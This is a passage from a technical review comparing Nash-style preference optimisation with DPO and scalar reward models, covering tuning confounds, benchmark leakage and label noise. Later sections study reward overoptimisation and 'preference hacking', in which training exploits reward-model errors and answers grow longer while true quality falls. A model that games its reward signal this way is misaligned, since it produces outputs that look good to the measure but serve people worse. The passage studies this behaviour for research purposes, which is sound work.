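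The gaps between models were less stable. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 15.1 when Claude was, and 2.0 when Mistral Large was. Nash-style methods often lead iterative DPO by only a few points, so a different judge could easily change their order.

Leakage from the judge is a less likely explanation for the gains of SPPO and INPO. Wu and colleagues labeled their training pairs with PairRM and used no GPT-4 responses, and Tsai and colleagues note that INPO reached an LC win rate of 42.6% with an open pairwise model and no proprietary model in the training loop. Some bias could still have reached these models indirectly if GPT-4's judgments had helped train the preference models. A DPO baseline trained with the same preference model would be exposed to the same bias but might absorb less of it. For example, Wu and colleagues' DPO and IPO models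 both learned from PairRM's labels, but IPO's final answers were about a quarter longer than DPO's.

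## Tuning and training recipe as rival explanations of the gains

Developers usually tune their own method more than the baselines they compare it with. They try several settings for the new method but often take the baselines' settings from earlier papers. If the new method then scores higher, part of its lead may come from the extra tuning (a tuning confound). Differences in training recipe cause a similar problem, for example when only one method reuses pairs from earlier rounds or learns from a stronger model's responses.

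Searching for good settings can raise a score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a developer tests five equally good settings on AlpacaEval, where a win rate of 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. By chance, the best of the five scores will be too high by up to 2 points on average.

Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's results depend strongly on the learning rate and on β. Loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor guide to choosing settings, because the settings that minimised it were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks. Mahadik concludes that developers need to tune DPO for each model, data set and evaluation. A DPO baseline that uses settings copied from other work may therefore score well below what DPO can achieve.

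### INPO with a scalar and a pairwise signal

Zhang and colleagues varied the preference signal and the training algorithm separately, which few studies of Nash-style methods do. They started from the Llama-3-8B SFT model that Dong and colleagues had used and trained it for three rounds. Either a Bradley–Terry (BT) reward model or a pairwise preference model picked the best and worst of eight responses, and the algorithm was either iterative DPO or INPO.

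| Algorithm and signal | AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC win rate, %) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO, BT reward | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO, pairwise model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO, pairwise model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO, BT reward | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO, pairwise model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

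Going from iterative DPO with the BT reward to INPO with the pairwise model adds 14.3 points on AlpacaEval and 13.6 on Arena-Hard. Changing only the algorithm and keeping the BT reward adds 9.3 and 10.5 of those points. So about two-thirds of the AlpacaEval gain and three-quarters of the Arena-Hard gain appear with a scalar reward, which can't represent cyclic preferences. Switching INPO to the pairwise model adds the remaining 5.0 and 3.1 points.

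The split depends on which change comes first. If iterative DPO switches to the pairwise model, it gains 0.2 points on AlpacaEval and 5.4 on Arena-Hard, and changing the algorithm then adds 14.1 and 8.2. In either order, the algorithm contributes more than the signal on both benchmarks. (On MT-Bench, whichever change comes second contributes more, but the whole gain there is only 0.21 points, which is within ordinary sampling error.)

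The results do not reliably show whether the pairwise model helps INPO more than DPO. On AlpacaEval, it improved INPO by 5.0 points and DPO by only 0.2, as one would expect if it captured real preference cycles and only a Nash-style algorithm could use them. That would support the case against scalar rewards, but on Arena-Hard the pairwise model helped DPO more than INPO. On each benchmark, the difference between the two gains combines four scores and has a standard error of three to four points.

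A simpler possible explanation for the remaining 5.0 and 3.1 points is that the pairwise model labels pairs more accurately. Zhang and colleagues attribute its advantage to better accuracy on RewardBench, and take this as a sign that general preferences matter. But RewardBench can't show that a model handles cycles, and the pairwise model's advantage in Ye and colleagues' tests was mostly in maths and code. Iterative DPO gained from the pairwise model on Arena-Hard, which contains many technical questions. DPO fits a single implicit score to each response, so better labels are a more natural explanation for that gain than cycles.

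INPO's method of selecting training pairs makes cycles an even less likely explanation. After the knockout tournament, Zhang and colleagues compare the best response with the worst and drop the pair if the best doesn't win. Suppose the tournament's winner W loses this comparison to its loser L. L must have lost in the first round to some response B, and W must have beaten either B or a response that beat B. Unless a tie is involved, these preferences form a cycle from W through B to L and back to W. INPO therefore discards exactly the pairs whose best and worst responses reveal a cycle. Cycles among the eight responses could still affect which ones win the tournament, but every training pair agrees with the bracket's ranking.

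To separate the effect of accuracy from that of cycles, one could train a scalar reward model to reproduce the pairwise model's average win rates and then run INPO with it. If the score stayed near 42.6%, the cycles would have contributed little.

The SPPO result is also evidence against crediting the gains to Nash-style training in general. With the same pairwise model, SPPO led iterative DPO by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval and trailed it by 0.4 on Arena-Hard. INPO led SPPO by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval and 8.6 on Arena-Hard. SPPO and INPO both aim at a Nash policy, but on both benchmarks the gap between them was larger than the gap between SPPO and iterative DPO.

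### Unequal tuning in the INPO experiments

INPO's larger lead comes from the algorithm, and unequal tuning could have affected that lead. Zhang and colleagues chose a step size η of 200 for INPO from five candidates (10, 100, 133, 200 and 500 in the notation used here) and gave the original reference model a weight of one-third. They ran iterative DPO and SPPO according to the published papers and public code, and report no similar search for either.

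The inequality in tuning was limited in some respects. INPO used the learning rate, batch size and learning-rate schedule from Dong and colleagues, without a separate search. The DPO settings also came from a recipe for the same starting model, prompts and reward model, so they were a reasonable match for the first DPO row in the table, although nobody had developed them for the pairwise model.

Still, the DPO baseline looks weak next to the original DPO run. Dong and colleagues' model gained 21.1 points on AlpacaEval and 23.5 on Arena-Hard, while Zhang and colleagues' version of the same recipe gained only 12.3 and 14.0. INPO with the BT reward gained 21.6 and 24.5, about as much as the original DPO run. The two teams measured different scores for the starting model, so their evaluation setups must have differed, and the gains aren't strictly comparable. But a large part of INPO's lead could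 come from an underperforming DPO baseline.

Scores for another baseline, SPPO, also varied. SPPO scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval in Zhang and colleagues' INPO study and 38.5% in their later ONPO study, which used the same kind of starting model. That 5.7-point difference is larger than the 5.0 points that the pairwise signal added to INPO.

INPO's lead over iterative DPO narrowed when Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. INPO scored 41.8% on AlpacaEval, against 35.4% for iterative DPO and 39.2% for SPPO. On Arena-Hard the scores were 42.5%, 37.1% and 37.9%. The lead over DPO fell from 14.3 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and from 13.6 to 5.4 on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruct model had less room to improve. But on AlpacaEval, INPO scored about the same from both starting models, and the lead shrank because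 DPO scored about seven points higher with the instruct model than with the earlier one. Iterative DPO keeps its starting model as the reference in every round, so it may depend more on a good starting point.

The pull towards a fixed reference model doesn't explain much of INPO's advantage. Without it, INPO scored 35.4% on AlpacaEval with the BT reward and 41.6% with the pairwise model, only 2.2 and 1.0 points lower. This version still differs from iterative DPO in using a squared loss with a target gap and a reference model that moves with the policy, but a scalar-reward method could use both. The tables also give no answer lengths, so they don't show how much of the lead on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction here, comes from longer answers.

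### Comparisons with equal tuning

If tuning explains many of the differences between training losses, they should shrink when all the losses get the same hyperparameter search. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested this with eight losses, including DPO and IPO. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on one public data set, then trained them on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates.

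Four of the losses depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, as DPO's does. With Llama 3.1 8B, these four scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, with margins of error of about two points. The other four treat each response separately and scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that this distinction matters most, and that after tuning all the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse, though some of the gap-based losses score slightly above DPO in their tables. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups were hard to tell apart.

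The same study shows how much tuning and recipe can raise win rates when the loss stays essentially the same. ORPO and ASFT, two of the eight methods, originally had no β and combined preference training with supervised fine-tuning in a single stage. Adding and tuning a β raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Moving supervised fine-tuning into a separate first stage had raised ORPO's win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%. These effects are as large as most of Nash-style methods' leads over iterative DPO.

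One of the eight losses, Cal-DPO, closely resembles SPPO's. It pushes the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) towards 1/(2β) for the chosen response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one, and adds a DPO-style term. If the preference model is certain of its labels, SPPO's loss sets the same two targets, with η in place of 1/β. Cal-DPO was in the lower-scoring group with both the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral. SPPO's advantage over DPO in other studies may therefore depend on fresh responses, or on how its developers tuned the two methods, and not only on the shape of its loss.

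All of these comparisons use a fixed set of pairs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not carry over to iterative training. The comparisons don't rule out a real advantage for INPO, which collects new pairs every round. But they put the burden of proof on anyone who credits a particular loss for the gains without tuning the alternatives equally.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested more losses, including SPPO's, but on school-level maths instead of chat. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 variants of DPO, using five random seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on the GSM8K test. SPPO scored 2.8 points higher and IPO 2.6 points higher, but no method was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of variants tested.

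This null result is weaker evidence than it seems. The correction is so strict that even ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement of the size SPPO showed. For twelve of the variants, all five seeds also ended with exactly the same training loss, because a bug fixed the order of the data. Still, the reported standard deviation of 2.3 points between DPO's runs shows how uncertain single runs can be.

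Li used default settings for each method instead of tuning them, and identical settings aren't the same as equal tuning. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) illustrates the difference. It was the only method that did significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points. Its loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and γ is a target margin. Li set β to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, and γ to 0.5. But SimPO divides by length, so the same β has a much weaker effect. To reach the target margin, the typical token in the chosen response would have to be about 150 times as probable as the typical token in the rejected one. Training therefore keeps pushing on nearly every pair, however well the model already separates the two responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the same settings, SimPO went from last place to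 first, so a ranking of methods at one size may not hold at another.

### A scalar rival with high scores

SimPO matters for the case against scalar rewards because it uses a scalar reward and has very high benchmark scores. It gives each response a single implicit reward, equal to β times the average log-probability of the response's tokens. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) classifies it as a Bradley–Terry method that needs no reference model. Like the original DPO, it trains on a fixed set of pairs.

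Tsai and colleagues cite a result from SimPO's developers in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with SimPO, reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval. From the same starting model, SPPO reached 38.8% in its developers' experiments, and INPO reached 41.8%. SimPO's training data and labels were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model can score in this range without a Nash-style method, a general preference function or repeated rounds of training. SimPO's score was well above the 34.4% of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Tsai and colleagues conclude that when a small model outscores a much larger one from the same family on this benchmark, that is not by itself evidence of a better algorithm.

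SimPO's scores need the same caution. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which introduces a newer loss, attributes SimPO's best results to several rounds of careful tuning and reports that its own method beats them without extensive trial and error. A DPO or INPO model might have matched SimPO with the same amount of tuning.

### An independent version of DNO

Most published results for Nash-style methods come from the teams that developed them. Tsai and colleagues reimplemented DNO-Prct, the practical version of DNO, from its published description and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1.

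Training ran in three rounds, each on a separate part of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. The current model wrote five responses to each prompt. GPT-4o, the teacher, wrote a sixth and then rated all six from 0 to 6. A response rated at least 5 could be the preferred one in a pair, and the other response normally had to be at least two points lower. Training used the ordinary DPO loss, with up to 30% of the previous round's pairs mixed in.

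With GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for the Llama model and from 6.8% to 18.4% for the Mistral model. Against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, it rose from 49.6% to 70.2% for Llama and from 18.4% to 38.2% for Mistral. DNO-Prct can therefore produce gains beyond the model and annotator that its developers used. However, GPT-4o served in several roles, so preference leakage could have inflated the figures.

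It is much less clear how DNO-Prct compares with other methods. Offline DPO brought the Llama model to 37.0%. SPPO and online DPO, which collects new pairs throughout training, finished at 31.3% and 29.9%, below where the model started. DNO-Prct scored more than 15 points higher than online DPO, even though the two methods use the same kind of loss. But Tsai and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for SPPO and online DPO, and they draw no conclusions about either method. SPPO's own developers had used it to raise a similar Llama model by 16 points.

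The learning rate alone had a large effect. Tsai and colleagues tried two values in each experiment, one ten times the other, and the win rates against GPT-4-0613 differed by 5 to 10 points. They also warn that the final scores will be too optimistic if they chose the learning rate with the same evaluation they report.

Small changes in the training code may have mattered as much. Besides the main run, Tsai and colleagues tested variations on DNO-Prct in two other pipelines. The table gives scores against GPT-4o for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

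| Training | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 35.5 | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0 | 37.6 | 2,173 |
| DNO-Prct, main run | 45.3 | 48.3 | 3,786 |
| DNO-Prct, pipeline for testing components | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| Same pipeline, no teacher responses | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| DNO-Prct, pipeline for testing rating margins | 37.7 | 42.9 | 2,931 |

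Both test pipelines used a rating margin of two points, but the length-controlled win rate was 43.9% in one and 37.7% in the other. The second pipeline limited training to 2,000 steps per round and built its pairs with different code. This 6.2-point difference between two versions of the same method is as large as SPPO's lead over its developers' own DPO run. Changing the margin from one to five points moved the win rate by only 2.4 points.

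Part of the 6.2-point difference may come from the length correction, since the second pipeline's raw win rate is 1.1 points higher. Another test in the first pipeline used three responses per prompt instead of five. That model had a raw win rate of 41.4% and an average length of 2,700 characters, both close to the figures for the second pipeline's model, but its length-controlled win rate was 46.0%, 8.2 points above the second pipeline's. The regression behind the correction estimates a separate length effect for each model, so it can raise a model's score if the model's longest answers tend to lose, as they might when they run on until they hit the token limit. Tsai and colleagues note that they haven't checked the correction on answers this long.

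The Llama model's answers became about 70% longer in the main run, a much smaller increase than the Mistral model's. GPT-4o's instructions for the top ratings called for concise answers, but the procedure did not control length directly.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Tsai and colleagues treat differences of a few points as only suggestive. They also say they didn't test the handling of intransitive preferences, the main motivation for methods like DNO. As in the original DNO experiments, the training labels came from numerical ratings, so they couldn't have contained cycles.

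### Fresh responses and teacher responses

Much of the gain of Nash-style methods over offline DPO could come from on-policy sampling, in which the model trains on responses it has just written, and from the use of a stronger teacher's responses. Neither part of the recipe depends on the form of the preference signal.

Tsai and colleagues cite two studies of on-policy sampling. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that neither data quality nor coverage fully explained the advantage of online over offline training, and pointed to on-policy sampling as the deciding factor. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that generating new responses only periodically worked about as well as generating them after every update, and much better than offline training. This fits the gain that Dong and colleagues got from making DPO iterative with a scalar reward.

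Li found a similar gap in maths. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an online reinforcement learning method scored 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 percentage points above offline DPO. The two methods differ in algorithm as well as sampling, but the online method used a scalar reward for each answer. Its advantage almost disappeared on MATH, a harder test.

On-policy sampling doesn't explain the leads of SPPO, INPO and ONPO over iterative DPO, provided that the DPO run refreshed its responses equally often.

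Teacher responses matter mainly for DNO. When Tsai and colleagues removed them, the length-controlled win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, almost exactly the score of offline DPO. The two runs used different data and amounts of training, so the match may be a coincidence. The raw win rate fell by less than a point, so the result again depends on the length correction. Against GPT-4-0613, the length-controlled win rate fell by 14.1 points, while the raw one rose by 1.9.

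A teacher might well help, because it supplies good responses from the start, which eases the exploration problem that Nan and colleagues designed DENPO to solve. In the first round of the main Llama run, GPT-4o, the teacher, rated its own responses 4.9 on average and the student's 3.3. The teacher's response was better in more than ten times as many teacher–student pairs as the student's was. By the third round, the student's average rating was slightly higher than the teacher's.

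If the teacher is responsible for much of the gain, simpler training on its responses might produce the same gain. According to Tsai and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers outperformed the more elaborate AI-feedback pipelines in their study, which used a weaker model's answers for fine-tuning and a stronger model for feedback. Tsai and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on GPT-4o's responses for comparison. They also didn't run offline DPO on the pairs from DNO-Prct's first round, which would have shown whether the later rounds added anything.

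Reusing pairs from earlier rounds also seems to help. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was 9.9 points lower than in the closest matching run, and the raw win rate was 3.5 points lower. Dong and colleagues' version of iterative DPO already trains on all earlier pairs, so this benefit isn't specific to Nash-style training either.

### A better algorithm is still a gain

Supporters of Nash-style methods can reply that a better algorithm is worth having regardless of why it works. INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval with an ordinary reward model, and a developer can use it that way today. This would also take slightly less computation, since ranking eight responses requires eight evaluations with a reward model but eleven comparisons with the tournament. Supporters can add that researchers arrived at INPO's loss through the theory of preference games, and that a theory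 can be useful for finding algorithms even if people's preferences contain few cycles.

This is a fair reply, as long as the lead holds up against an equally well-tuned DPO. But it supports only part of the fourth premise, which is that the benchmark gains show Nash-style training repairing a flaw in scalar rewards. The gains may well be real, but the reply gives no reason to believe that they come from this repair. INPO's results with the BT reward suggest that most of them don't, because every training pair was still chosen using a scalar reward. The reply also doesn't support the other three premises, about whether preferences are cyclic, whether cycles cause the failures of scalar-trained models, and whether Nash-style training fixes those failures. It gives developers a reason to try INPO's loss, but not yet to replace the reward model.

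## Noise and overoptimization as causes of scalar-reward failure

Chat models trained on scalar rewards tend to pad their answers, and with enough training their quality can fall while their reward keeps rising. The second premise in the case against scalar rewards is that cyclic preferences are an important cause of these failures. But the failures have two rival explanations that don't involve cycles. Random errors in the labels may have made the reward model inaccurate, or training may have exploited any errors in the reward model, which is called overoptimization.

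The explanations make different predictions about what happens when developers change one part of the training.

| Change | If cycles are the cause | If label noise is the cause | If overoptimization is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner labels | Failures remain | Failures shrink | Failures shrink or start later |
| Larger reward model | Failures remain | Little change | Failures shrink or start later |
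| Longer training | Win rate against the starting model keeps rising, but other opponents may win | Gains are smaller than the reward suggests, but quality doesn't fall | Quality rises, then falls, while the reward keeps rising |
| Pairwise signal instead of a scalar | Failures shrink on prompts with cycles | Little change | Quality still rises, then falls |

Noise and overoptimization overlap because noisy labels make the reward model less accurate and therefore easier to exploit. Cleaner labels should help with both, but they shouldn't fix failures caused by real preference cycles. Cleaning removes only the false cycles that labeling errors create (a fraction ε(1 − ε) of triples at error rate ε).

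The prediction for cycles under longer training follows from a result by Munos and colleagues. They showed that a Bradley–Terry (BT) reward fitted to enough pairs of the starting model's responses ranks those responses by their true win rates against that model, even if preferences are cyclic. Training towards higher rewards therefore keeps raising the win rate against the starting model. In the earlier example of a 70% cycle and a starting model that favours A, training moves the policy towards C, which wins 56% of comparisons with the starting model but only 30% with B. Cycles can thus let a policy lose to a new opponent, but they can't by themselves lower its win rate against the starting model.

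### Overoptimization without cycles or noise

Overoptimization is hard to study with people because measuring true quality throughout training takes a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained to follow instructions. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred.

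They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

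Two simple formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, then

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the curves, and this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

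Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but beyond that point all of them improved with more data. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, whereas going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it overoptimized by about the same amount.

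The true preferences in this experiment came from a single score per response, so they contained no cycles, and the labels contained no random errors. The labels did depart from the BT formula, which never gives a response a 100% chance of winning, but a scalar reward could still rank every pair correctly. An imperfect reward model and enough optimisation are therefore sufficient to make quality rise and then fall, even without cyclic preferences or label noise.

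Gao and colleagues also explain why noise alone would look different. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score then selects partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gain in true reward of

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the gain is half a point. Noise of this kind makes progress slower than the proxy score implies, but never reverses it. The decline has been attributed mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy that has learned this pattern will keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

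The experiment doesn't prove that cycles are harmless in real chat training. It used GPT-3 models, and a gold model can't reproduce everything that people want. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they intend. Cycles could add to the damage in practice, but a fall in quality during scalar-reward training doesn't by itself show that people's preferences are cyclic.

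### The same decline in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows a similar decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC (a hinge loss) at seven KL budgets each, using GPT-4 to judge the models' summaries against those in the data set.

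For all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell. With loose KL constraints, the best model often appeared after a quarter of a pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula from the earlier study fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it.

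DPO, IPO and SLiC can shift probability to responses missing from the data because their losses depend only on the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response. Suppose there are three possible responses and the data compare only the first two. Halving the probability of both leaves the gap and the loss unchanged, but the lost probability has to go to the third response, which nobody has evaluated. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small artificial environment that all three methods give substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

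This flaw does not depend on whether a scalar or a pairwise model chose the winner. INPO's loss, for example, also has it. Drawing new responses in the next round helps, because the neglected responses then appear in the data and can be evaluated by the preference model. SPPO's separate target for each response also limits the problem.

Training exploited other weaknesses besides length. Adding a length correction to DPO's objective changed the curve but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward on preference pairs was not clearly related to the quality of its summaries. A method that predicts preferences more accurately therefore won't necessarily train a better policy.

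These experiments used real preference data, so cycles may have contributed to the decline. But the decline followed the same pattern as in the experiment where the ground truth was a scalar, and it depended on model size and KL budget, as expected from overoptimization. A limit on what scalars can represent would not explain why a larger model, with the same kind of implicit scalar reward, declined less.

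### When the order is enough

Cleaner labels offer a test of the noise explanation, but first it helps to know which errors in a reward model matter. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. If it does, best-of-n sampling picks the same response as it would with the true reward, and iterative DPO picks the same best and worst responses for its training pairs, even if the Bradley-Terry formula gets every probability wrong.

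Sun and colleagues show how the BT formula could arise from labelling. In their account, each response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and chooses the response with the higher total. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the choices follow the BT formula exactly. If the biases follow a normal distribution, the choices follow the Thurstone model, another standard model of comparisons. Both models have the same underlying ranking. Sun and colleagues also show that an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether a response won its comparison, can recover this ranking.

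Random labelling errors needn't change the order either, if there are enough labels. Suppose people truly prefer A to B with probability p, and a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random. The observed preference is

ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

which is above one half whenever p is. With p = 80% and ε = 20%, it is 68%. The cost is in data, because the margin is smaller. For close comparisons, errors in 20% of the labels mean that one needs about 2.8 times as many labels to identify the better response. At 30%, one needs about six times as many.

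Preference data for chat has far too few comparisons per response to average out errors this way. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had taken part in 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model must learn which features of a response predict a win. Its accuracy depends on the quality and variety of the data as a whole. Systematic errors, such as a shared preference for long answers, don't average out even with many comparisons.

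The argument about order has two limits. Methods that use the size of the reward, such as PPO with a KL penalty, can produce a different policy when the order is right but the scale is wrong. The argument also assumes that a correct order exists, so it doesn't apply when preferences are truly cyclic. It does narrow the second premise, because a poor fit to the BT formula can be harmless. Critics of scalar rewards therefore need to point to failures in which no ranking would have been good enough.

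### Better data for the same scalar model

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how much a scalar reward can improve without changing its form. (They are a different group from the one that proved the theorem about cycles.) They suspected that open reward models performed poorly because their training data was narrow and carelessly labelled. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million after cleaning, and trained eight reward models on them with the ordinary BT loss.

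The cleaning had two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines for factual claims and running code where necessary. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for pairs that resembled the current reward model's mistakes and had those labelled next. This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions more without human help.

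The table compares some of the new models with earlier ones. PPE Preference tests agreement with real human choices, and the average covers seven benchmarks. Every model in the table gives one score per response.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench 2 (%) | PPE Preference (%) | Average of seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 | 8 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 | 27 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 71.2 |
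| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 | 70 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 | 3 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 77.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 8 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

The new 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 beats the old one based on Llama by 10.2 points on average. Part of this gain could come from the newer starting model. But the new 3-billion-parameter Llama model beats the old 8-billion-parameter one by 8 points, which a better starting model is unlikely to explain on its own. By comparison, Huang and colleagues gained at most 1.7 points on RewardBench 2 by adding a cyclic term to a Bradley-Terry reward.

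Changing the loss function worked less well. Among reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the original Skywork model had the highest average score, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. Liu and colleagues caution that this result holds only for that family of models.

The improvement on PPE Preference matters most for the second premise. Ye and colleagues suggested that the roughly 70% accuracy of reward models might be evidence that scalars can't capture human preferences. On this benchmark, better data raised the accuracy of BT models from the low 60s to about 70%, so many of the earlier errors weren't caused by the form of the reward. The remaining 30% could include ties, disagreements between people, labelling errors or cycles, which can't be separated using the score alone.

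The results don't isolate the effect of label noise, because the new data was both cleaner and several hundred times larger than the 80,000 pairs the project began with. Liu and colleagues report that, in further experiments, the quality of the data contributed as well as its quantity. The second stage also kept pairs without relabelling them if the current BT reward model was already confident about them, so the filter may have favoured preferences that a scalar can represent. This possible bias can't explain better agreement with independently collected human choices, but it means the training data can't be used to estimate how common cycles are.

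A more accurate reward model can still be overoptimized, because it may be right about ordinary responses but wrong about the unusual ones that training produces. Liu and colleagues found that raising a model's score on the original RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% often did not improve its results on other tests.

### A pairwise model can be exploited too

Replacing the scalar with a pairwise model does not cure overoptimization, because pairwise models also have exploitable errors. When the GPM described earlier supplied the training signal for one chat model, the chat model's answers grew to over 3,000 characters while its win rates fell. Researchers sometimes call this preference hacking, by analogy with reward hacking.

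Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) analyze the risk mathematically in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. Their method, Best-of-Nash, leaves the chat model unchanged. It samples N responses to a prompt, uses a pairwise model to compare all of them, calculates the Nash policy of the resulting game, and draws its answer from that policy. They measure success by the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half.

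The gap depends on two quantities. The first, ε, is the typical error in the pairwise model's probabilities on responses from the chat model (unrelated to the labelling error rate above). The second is coverage, C, which is large if the chat model rarely produces some of the possible responses. With enough samples, Best-of-Nash keeps the gap below 3εC. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can get the gap below about εC/2.8.

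The proof uses a game in which the pairwise model narrowly prefers one response to all the others but may be wrong about a single pair. In one version of the true preferences, the favourite is best, and in another, a second response narrowly beats it. The algorithm receives the same learned preferences in both versions, so it can't be right in both. Computing a Nash equilibrium therefore can't correct an error in the learned preferences.

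The corresponding limit for scalar rewards grows only with the square root of coverage. With 100 equally likely responses, C is 100, so the error is multiplied by about 100 in the general case and about 10 in the scalar case. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that alignment at inference time is fundamentally harder with general preferences. The two limits aren't exactly comparable, because the scalar result measures lost reward and assumes that a reward exists, while theirs measures defeat by the strongest opponent. Both also describe worst cases. Still, they don't support the idea that dropping the scalar makes a learned signal safer to optimise.

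The experiments are more favourable to pairwise models. Hosseini and colleagues trained a BT reward model and a pairwise model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data, then used each to choose among 128 responses per prompt. The BT reward raised the expected win rate against a human-preferred answer from 47% to 64%, and the pairwise model with Best-of-Nash to 68%. If this test used 100 prompts, like their main experiments, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

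A further test suggests that little of the pairwise model's advantage comes from handling cycles. It still uses a pairwise model, but gives each response a single score, its average win rate against the other samples, and picks the response with the highest score. With the same chat model as the previous test but a different pairwise model, this rule scored 72.5% on summaries, compared with 73.5% for Best-of-Nash. On one set of general instructions it scored 67.9%, compared with 68.8% for Best-of-Nash, and on another it scored 45.7%, compared with 48.8%.

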